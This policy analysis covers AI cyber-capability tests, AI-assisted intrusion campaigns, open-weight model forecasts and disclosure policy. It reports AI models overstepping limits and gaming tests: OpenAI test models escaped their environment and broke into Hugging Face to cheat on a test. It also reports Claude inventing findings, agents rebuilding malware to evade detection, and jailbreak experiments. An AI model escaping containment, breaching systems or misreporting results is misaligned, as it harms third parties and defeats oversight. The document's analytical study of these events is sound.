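By late 2026 UK AISI needed a harder test than The Last Ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

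AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise". Nobody knew whether there was a way through, unlike in The Last Ones, where the designers had left one.

The institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The table gives the results that Mathur and Help Net Security took from the institute's publications.

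| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None; number of runs not reported | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The Wilson interval is 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and 74% to 100% for 11 in 11. If Sol also had about a dozen runs, its true success rate on this cyber range could be as high as 24%. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Sol and the two Astra models, although it could explain the gap between the Mythos checkpoints.

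These intervals apply only to repeated attempts on this one network, so they don't estimate the share of other hardened networks that Astra could take over. Twelve runs on each of ten different networks would be much better evidence of that share than 120 runs on Zero Energy.

The test conditions affect how far the result applies elsewhere. Most of the limits below come from Help Net Security's summary of UK AISI's technical report. Mathur adds that internet access was turned off. The second column is an interpretation.

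| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the released models |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents | Overstates success against a monitored network |
| Some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, were off because they did not work well in the simulation | Overstates success against a network that uses them |
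| The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later | Overstates success against an up-to-date network |
| A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login credentials | Overstates what they could do from the intended starting point |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems | Unclear: there was less to search but also less to exploit |
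| The goal was narrow | Leaves open whether the models could have stolen data or disrupted the business |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates their ability |
| No human steered them, and a better scaffold or bigger budget might have helped | Understates their ability |

The router error matters most because it affects what the test was meant to show. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another site's summary, says that the NCSC's review of the design found no complete route to the goal. But the models attacked a network that someone had built slightly wrong, so the result can't show that the design itself was breakable or that the models saw a weakness in it that the government's experts had missed.

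However, many real networks also differ from their designs. The error made the range easier, but it was still difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it probably started with the same advantage. UK AISI plans to correct the error in the next version and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

According to The Jakarta Post, the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a sensible description of the models' skill from the position they were given, since more money, better tools or human help should only improve the result. But the result is not a floor for what criminals can do with the public version of Astra against a defended company, because nearly every condition in the upper half of the table made the test easier than such an attack would be.

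The absence of defenders is harder to allow for. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that Astra's ability to hide had not kept up with its other skills. Diario TI reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh also thought such attacks would be detectable, but added that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A median run that started at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, when many security teams would be starting work.

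No common standard defines a "hardened" target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while UK AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. Both can be right, because they tested different systems. OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber level also depends on the word. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy seems to test something close to the second ability. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live company networks, so having a larger or messier network isn't enough reason for a company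 to dismiss the result.

The speed of the result is also a problem for testers. According to Diario TI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month. The public report followed about two weeks later, on 1 December. At the median cost, the twelve runs would have come to about $2,000, which is very little compared with five months of expert work on a range that is already less useful now that the first models have solved it.

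### Budget, scaffold and effort

A score also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. In April, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each range attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The reported success rate of 3 in 10 therefore applies only to that limit, and a determined attacker might use more tokens.

Zero Energy shows how much a token limit can affect a score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so half of the runs used at least that many. If the testers had stopped every run at 73 million, they would have reported about 6 successes in 12. Under the 2.5-million limit used for time horizons, almost certainly no run would have finished. An official who saw only the score might then have concluded that the danger was a year away, even though the model was just as capable.

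The scaffold can matter just as much. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on AgentFlow, which automatically redesigns scaffolds. With the model held fixed, publicly ranked scaffolds scored from 20% to 80% on the same 89 tasks. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. It needed a cluster of 192 graphics processors for a week, which most criminals couldn't easily get but a state could.

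Effort includes the hours people spend fixing tools, rewriting instructions and working out why a run got stuck. Reports seldom give the number of hours, though it may explain why one laboratory gets a better result than another from the same model.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If logs confirm that a model took over a range, it was capable of doing so with that scaffold and budget. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens, had a poor tool, refused part of the task, hit a bug in the range or been unlucky. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%.

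In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. UK AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial systems, which an official might otherwise have told power companies. A month later the newer checkpoint completed the whole range.

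Agencies also need to check successes, because a model may reach the goal through a mistake in the range, or a tester may accept a wrong answer that looks right. An agency can usually settle these doubts by reading the logs, but it can't use them to find out what a model would have done with a scaffold that nobody tried.

### Does the score belong to the model?

Riegler and colleagues accept that scaffolds can raise a score, but they argue that tests credit the model with capability that belongs to the whole system. They also argue that tests overstate harm.

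To show this misplaced credit, they built a system for finding vulnerabilities around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The system found all 9 weaknesses they had planted in a piece of software. Then they removed the handmade parts, including pattern matching, a prepared collection of exploits and an automatic check for crashes. The same model found none of the 9 when they required a crash as proof, and 2 when naming the right line of code was enough. Reporting the first result as the model's score would have greatly overstated what the model could do on its own.

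It is an extreme case, though, since they combined a very weak model with a scaffold that contained much of the answer. On Zero Energy, the models received an objective, and nobody knew in advance how to reach it. Two models performed far better than a third on the same range. If UK AISI used the same scaffold for all three, the difference must come from the models. Riegler and colleagues' argument is stronger against absolute scores and against comparisons between laboratories that each use their own scaffold.

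The evidence on harm comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers used small models to generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for explosives instructions, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged the replies and classified 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those replies and found no harmful content that anyone could act on. The judge had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, 60.9% of attacks were classified as successful, and 45.8% produced something usable.

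The figure of zero rests on one person's reading, and the team did not record the individual decisions. Automated graders using a published scoring guide also found Claude much safer than GPT-4o, but the two that scored every reply put Claude's rate of harmful replies at 4.9% and 11.6%. Newer models have replaced both models tested. More importantly, the experiment measured how well safeguards hold and how well a machine judges them. On a cyber range, the model either gains control of the target or it doesn't, so this kind of false success shouldn't arise.

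As Anthropic understood it, the June export controls on its models were prompted by a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Officials needed to know how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, but there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in comparable conditions. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies working on the scale.

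The opposite worry, that tests understate what models can do, has more support in the evidence since April 2026. Mythos Preview's scores were still climbing when its budget ran out. Scores on UK AISI's short tasks reached their ceiling, and the institute badly misjudged how long Zero Energy would last. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking skill emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, developers may not notice the skill in models they never trained to hack, and testers who look only at specialised cyber models will miss it.

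The two worries are compatible because a score describes a model together with its scaffold, budget and conditions. A prepared scaffold can make a weak model look strong, and a poor one can hide what a strong model could do. Which mistake is more harmful depends on the decision. A hospital preparing for an attack needs to know what the whole system can do, whether the danger comes from the model or from the software around it. An official considering withdrawing a model needs to know how much of the danger would go with it, because withdrawal would achieve little if attackers could put another model into the same scaffold and do nearly as well.

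Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever assembles and controls the system should have a duty to assess it. That would fill a gap in current testing, which mostly covers developers' models. It would do less about attackers who build their own scaffolds, because they won't submit assessments.

### A checklist for reading a test report

- Which version did the testers use, and when? A developer may change a pre-release model before launch, so ask whether anyone repeated the test on the released one.
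- Were the safeguards on? If they were off, look for a separate test of how hard they are to get around.
- What did the model have at the start? Check for login details, internal access, source code or hints, including any that it received by accident.
- What counted as success, and who confirmed it? An objective check, such as control of a particular machine, is better than another model's opinion. Somebody should also have read the logs.
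- How many runs were there, including any that the testers cut short or left out? Work out the interval before comparing two models or repeating a claim that one is twice as good.
- What was the limit on tokens or time, and were scores still rising when the model reached it? If so, treat the result as a minimum at that budget.
- Did every model have the same scaffold, and how much work went into it? Without that information, a comparison between two models may really be a comparison between two teams of engineers.
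- Could the model have seen the answers in training? Prefer results on recent flaws or on networks that nobody has published.
- Which defences were running, and was anyone responding to alerts? Ask for a list, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning.
- What could an attacker already do without this model? If the report has no comparison with older models, ordinary tools or unaided people, it can't show how much the model adds.
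- How many different targets did the testers use? Be wary of a general claim about company networks that rests on a single range.
- If the model failed, did the testers find out where and why? Until they have, don't let a plan depend on the model being unable to do it.

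## Judging what real attackers can do with these models

A minister might ask whether criminals will use an AI model to take over a hospital network in the next six months. To answer, an analyst can start with test results such as UK AISI's, but has to combine them with evidence on access, intent and defences.

For hospitals, past ransom demands help assessors judge attackers' intent, while inspection reports and patching records show how good the defences are. Cases in which attackers stole accounts add to the evidence on their access.

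Assessors can combine capability, access, intent and defences by giving each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, then multiplying the four. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a good enough model exists, a 60% chance that criminals can get it within six months, a 90% chance that at least one group then tries it on hospitals, and a 90% chance that at least one of those hospitals has weak enough defences. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 44%.

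Access is the most doubtful step here, so the analyst should look for better evidence about it. If the minister asked about one named hospital, the last two steps would matter much more. With a 5% chance that anyone tries the model there and a 50% chance that the defences fail, the overall probability drops to about 1%. Multiplying also guards against the common mistake of thinking a whole attack is likely because each step is likely. If each of four steps has a 70% chance, the chance that all four succeed is only 24% (0.7⁴).

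### The words for probability

Intelligence assessments usually give probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that most judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. To stop readers from interpreting the words differently, the British and American systems both tie each term to a range of probabilities. The American ranges below come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

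| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
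| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales can give different words for the same probability. A British analyst would call the 44% in the hospital example a "realistic possibility", and an American would call it "unlikely". A hospital manager who read both assessments might think the two governments disagreed, so a joint assessment should print the probability range next to the word.

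Companies and many officials don't use these scales. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks. He may have meant 55–75% by "likely", but "possible" has no set range. The British guidance warns analysts against using "might" for the same reason.

Analysts also rate their confidence separately from probability. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Judgements about frontier models will often get a low rating because the subject changes so quickly, even when the test evidence is good. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. ODNI also requires them to explain how a judgement would change if its assumptions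 were wrong and, where appropriate, to name the indicators that would change it. Planners can turn these assumptions and indicators into planning assumptions and triggers.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first publicly reported case of attackers handing most of an espionage campaign to a model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

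Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen login details, and the choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The 80–90% figure leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework around Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. His estimate is probably more useful to a planner than the percentage, because it gives some idea of how many more targets the same staff could attack.

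Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. People had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle was smaller by November 2026, when the Astra models took over UK AISI's hardest range without anyone steering them.

Critics doubted how much of the campaign was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in.

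Others objected that they couldn't check the account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that a particular attacker leaves behind. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs.

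The attribution to China is also hard to assess from outside. Anthropic has "high confidence" in it, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who kept office hours and took weekends off, but said he couldn't disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model, and wondered whether the group wanted people to notice. Under the American standard, "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgement but not its probability, so an official who repeats the claim should ask Anthropic for both.

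If the attribution is right, the campaign is good evidence that a state-backed group could get access to a frontier model and chose to attack with it, but much weaker evidence of how much the model added to what the group could already do.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the company had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

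One Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its activity matched public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until those products no longer detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

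Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. If so, investigators can no longer infer from the quality of an attack that a state was behind it. But Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the most notable cases, which are not typical. It also had no comparison group of similar attackers working without Claude, so its estimates of how much the model added are informed guesses.

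The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking cases that involved its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, and it cites their stronger safeguards as an explanation. Limited access to Mythos or undetected misuse could also explain this. Criminals did serious damage with models less capable than the ones that most worried governments.

Account checks can also fail when an attacker uses a stolen key. In one of these cases, the attacker used a victim's AI access key for about three weeks, so banning the attacker's own accounts would have made no difference.

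### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking capability, and it had made them less likely to refuse such work. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. They escaped the test environment and looked for information at Hugging Face that would let them cheat on the test.

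In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

This is the best public evidence that hacking skill measured in tests can also work on a live network. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders, whereas Hugging Face was running a real service and responding to attacks, and the models still got in. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so failure on a very hard range doesn't mean that a model is harmless to ordinary companies. (The unreleased model may have done most of the damage, which makes this comparison less certain.)

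One intrusion can't show how often such attacks would succeed. The models also had weaker safeguards than the public versions, and one was unavailable to criminals. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools.

The usual questions about attackers fit this case poorly because no person intended to attack Hugging Face. A threat model that listed only criminals and foreign states would not have covered this intruder. Since July, planners have had good reason to include AI developers' own test systems in their threat models.

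### Attacks that nobody reports

All of these cases became public because somebody noticed and disclosed them, so they are not a random sample of attacks. An analyst who treats them as one will misjudge which models attackers use and how well the attacks work.

Closed models are over-represented because their makers can watch what customers do, while nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. Anthropic, for instance, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the set leaves out any misuse that escaped both. Careless attackers are probably over-represented too. But companies prefer to write about striking cases, which can make ordinary misuse look more advanced than it is.

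Even a developer with full access to its own systems can miss an attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from as early as 13 May. OpenAI disclosed part of this in August, but an independent researcher later found probing that seemed to go further. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

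A lack of known cases is reassuring only if somebody would probably have seen them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a criminal group is using an open-weight model, and that investigators would notice within six months 20% of the time. If six months pass with no sighting, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%,

which is hardly a change. If investigators would notice 90% of the time, it falls to 9%. When an agency announces that it has seen no misuse, as CSA Singapore did in April 2026, officials should ask how much misuse it could have seen.

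### How good the open-weight models are

Officials depend more on tests of open-weight models because there is so little evidence of how attackers use them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, which gave defenders at most a few days' warning before the weights were due.

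The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which is Chinese and was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
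|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes' charts show 95% confidence intervals. Kimi K3's interval for overall hacking capability is wider than the other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The Wilson formula gives rough intervals for the counts in the table. With no successes in 41, the true success rate could be as high as about 9%, while 20 in 41 gives a range of about 34% to 64%, so chance can't explain that gap. On The Last Ones, one success in 10 runs gives about 2% to 40%, and seven in 10 gives about 40% to 89%. That gap is therefore probably real, but ten runs are too few to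 show how big it is.

The table also makes the American models look more dangerous to an ordinary company than they are, because the testers switched off the models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so a criminal could use much more of the capability the table shows for it.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private company Irregular, also reports a clear improvement over earlier open-weight models. Kimi K3 was more reliable in long attacks, although it had no confirmed successes on the company's harder set of tasks.

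UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from a slightly earlier set of tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute paired each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so it trailed by more than seven months there.

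UK AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The capability may also be cheaper to use by the time it reaches an open model. A long run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for either Opus model.

### From a lag to a date

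UK AISI measured the lag between releases, so the calculation should start from the release date of the first closed model with the capability. A test date is a reasonable substitute only if the test happened close to release.

Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one would be able to do the same between August and November 2026. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, which would move the estimate to between October 2026 and February 2027.

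Kimi K3 completed the range in July, before any of these dates. It may be less reliable than Mythos Preview, but a hospital group that used the older lag and expected the first success in October would have been almost three months late.

The same method gives dates for Zero Energy. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so an open-weight model could match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. GPT-6 Astra also beat the range, however, and OpenAI had already given it to the US government by early September. Counting from then gives early January to early April 2027, and a cautious planner should use the earlier dates. An analyst might write it up like this:

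> An open-weight model will likely be able to take over a network like Zero Energy by the end of June 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a few models and the lag has been changing.

The range of dates is not a confidence interval. It comes from a handful of comparisons, and several things could make it wrong:

- Open-weight developers may be unable to repeat the most recent jumps, which would push the dates back.
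- They may stop publishing weights, or find it harder to train on the outputs of American models. Either would also delay wide availability.
- Somebody may steal or leak a closed model's weights, in which case the lag drops to zero for that model.
- A better scaffold may make an existing open-weight model good enough, with no new release to serve as a warning.
- Attackers may not need an open-weight model at all if they can use stolen accounts or get past a closed model's safeguards.
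- The model may need more computing power than most criminals can afford. States would then have the capability well before ordinary gangs did.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use these models too, and trusted partners often get them first. If defenders have used that time well, it matters less when attackers catch up.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the bodies that advise the US government on science, predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term. It argues that attackers can use AI to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people in fewer steps and less time, and that they need only one way in. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up.

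The consultation makes no formal findings, and the National Academies acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence, so their view is a reasoned forecast. Anthropic's 2026 cases give it some support. An attacker who takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours can finish before a security team has agreed on what to do, and attackers who rebuild malware automatically make each new detection less useful.

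Defenders have several months to search for flaws using models that attackers can't easily get. They can also see their own source code and networks, which outsiders usually can't. The National Academies think this could eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, if AI lets them monitor, test and repair their systems continuously.

Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face used it to detect and analyse its intruder, and Anthropic used Claude to work through the data from the 2025 campaign. CyberScoop reported that an AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the rankings at companies that pay researchers to report flaws. AgentFlow's ten browser zero-days went to the browser's maker, which could fix them. Anthropic argues that the abilities behind the 2025 campaign are crucial for defence, though it sells the models.

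Most of the evidence on the defenders' side concerns finding flaws and spotting intruders. Little of it covers how quickly organisations can fix those flaws, which is where the National Academies expect defenders to struggle. Both sides could be right about different organisations. A browser maker with its own engineers and early access to a frontier model may already be better off. A town council that relies on a supplier for patches and one overworked person to install them is probably worse off, and will stay that way until it can install patches faster than attackers can exploit the flaws.

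## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

Early testing helps defenders only if they learn what the testers found. An agency that has watched a model break into a test network can alert the maker of the software, brief hospitals, publish a score or keep quiet. Much of what helps defenders would also help attackers, so officials have to decide what to release and who should get it first.

### What each audience needs

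| Audience | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the affected software | The versions at risk, steps to reproduce the flaw, and the date when the agency will tell others | The overall capability of the model that found it |
| Critical services, such as hospitals and power companies | Which products are at risk, what to do first and by when | The exploit and the test method |
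| Legislators | How capable models are, how sure the agency is, and what powers or money it lacks | Details of individual flaws |
| Allied governments | Enough about the method to judge the result, and permission to pass warnings on | The exploit, unless they run the same product |
| Rival governments | Quick notice of an accident that could look like an attack | Nearly everything else |
| The public | What has changed, and whether they need to do anything | Technical detail |

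The order of disclosure can matter as much as the content. If an agency warns users about a flaw in a product before its maker has a patch, most users can do little except disconnect the product, while attackers learn where to look. The maker should usually hear first. Critical services should hear before the public if they can take some step to protect themselves before the patch is ready.

Allies that rely on others' findings, as New Zealand and Singapore did in April 2026, can't easily catch mistakes in them. They also need permission to pass a warning on. A classified briefing doesn't help a hospital's security manager much if she can't tell the finance director why a system has to go offline.

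Rivals can read whatever a government publishes, but it should tell them privately and quickly when its country's AI agents have broken into their systems without orders. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American attack. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could prevent this misunderstanding if officials on both sides use it within hours and believe what they hear.

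### Flaws, capability levels, test methods and decision rules

An assessment can contain details of a specific flaw, a judgement of how capable a model is, a description of how the testers reached that judgement, and a rule for what the government will do about it. An agency can release any of these without the others, so officials who keep the whole assessment secret will withhold more than they need to.

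A specific flaw is most dangerous before a patch exists. Once a patch is available, users need to hear about it. In October 2026 the NSA recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. An administrator who read the advisory could check whether her servers used PHP and install the patches the same day.

A model's capability level can't be patched the way a software vulnerability can. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy helped every defender judge what was coming without giving attackers any instructions. Attackers could learn from it which model was worth stealing or jailbreaking, but they could have guessed that from OpenAI's own launch material.

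Publishing a test method lets outsiders check the result, but it can spoil the test, because developers may train on the tasks, deliberately or not. Testers can get most of the benefit by publishing the number of runs, the token limit and the state of the safeguards while keeping the tasks private.

A government might decide to ask for a delay if a model completes a certain cyber range in half of its attempts. Developers and their customers can use this rule to plan, and it doesn't reveal any security flaw. The main risk is that a developer will aim to score just below the threshold.

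### How the US decides whether to repair a flaw

These choices get harder when the agency wants to use the flaw itself. The NSA can report a zero-day to the software's maker, but then foreign targets get the patch along with everyone else. If it keeps the zero-day to break into those targets' networks, everyone else who uses the software stays exposed too.

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies. These include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

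The case for repair depends on how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs this against how much the flaw would contribute to intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers the harm to American companies and alliances if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The board then either tells the maker about the flaw or keeps it secret, and each year it reviews every flaw it has kept secret.

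Outsiders have disagreed for years about whether this process favors disclosing flaws or keeping them secret. At a hacker conference in 2016, Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, asked his audience how many flaws the NSA was holding. Most raised their hands for hundreds and nobody for dozens, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Healey argued that they misunderstood the process and that the stockpile was much smaller than people believed. Fortune (2016) also quoted critics who complained that the process put the US at a disadvantage because its rivals faced less scrutiny. They wanted the government to stockpile more flaws because the spread of encryption was closing off other ways to gather intelligence.

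Privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favours secrecy. His example is Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it, which the NSA denied. Soghoian also thinks the process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, in which case no board would have to weigh a discovery like the ones AI companies disclosed in December 2026.

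AI should change how the board weighs these cases, because it makes other people more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose a hostile group has a 1% chance of finding it each month. The flaw then has an 89% chance of staying secret for a year (0.99¹²). If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance of it staying secret for a year falls to 28%, and a yearly review is much too slow. These rates are illustrative, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute. An agency with a strong model could also replace a lost flaw more easily, so each one it keeps is worth less.

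*Technologies and Time Tempers*, an academic study of how the US discloses flaws under the process, argues against treating secrecy purely as a matter of officials' strategy. That fits the arithmetic above, since officials can decide to keep a flaw secret for three years but can't stop other people's models from finding it.

The charter also lets the government make exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners. If an AI company reports a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, the board may never get to vote on it. A developer that wants a flaw fixed should tell the software's maker directly rather than rely on an agency to do so.

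### When the agency also breaks into networks

In June 2026 Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for hacking, even though Anthropic was offering the model to selected institutions to help them build defences. The NSA is not known to have confirmed this publicly. If it is true, the agency has an operational interest in a model of the kind it assesses under the executive order, and its warnings about such models could lead others to fix flaws it could have exploited.

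History gives people reason to worry about a conflict of interest, even though the conflict doesn't show that any particular decision was wrong. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, describe how the NSA subverted a standard issued by NIST, the civilian standards agency. The standard was for generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys that nobody can guess. The weakness let the NSA easily decrypt supposedly secure communications. After Edward Snowden's disclosures exposed the subversion in 2013, some governments and companies became more eager to develop their own standards. NIST can't simply avoid working with the NSA because, as it acknowledged at the time, the law requires it to consult the agency (NIST, 2013).

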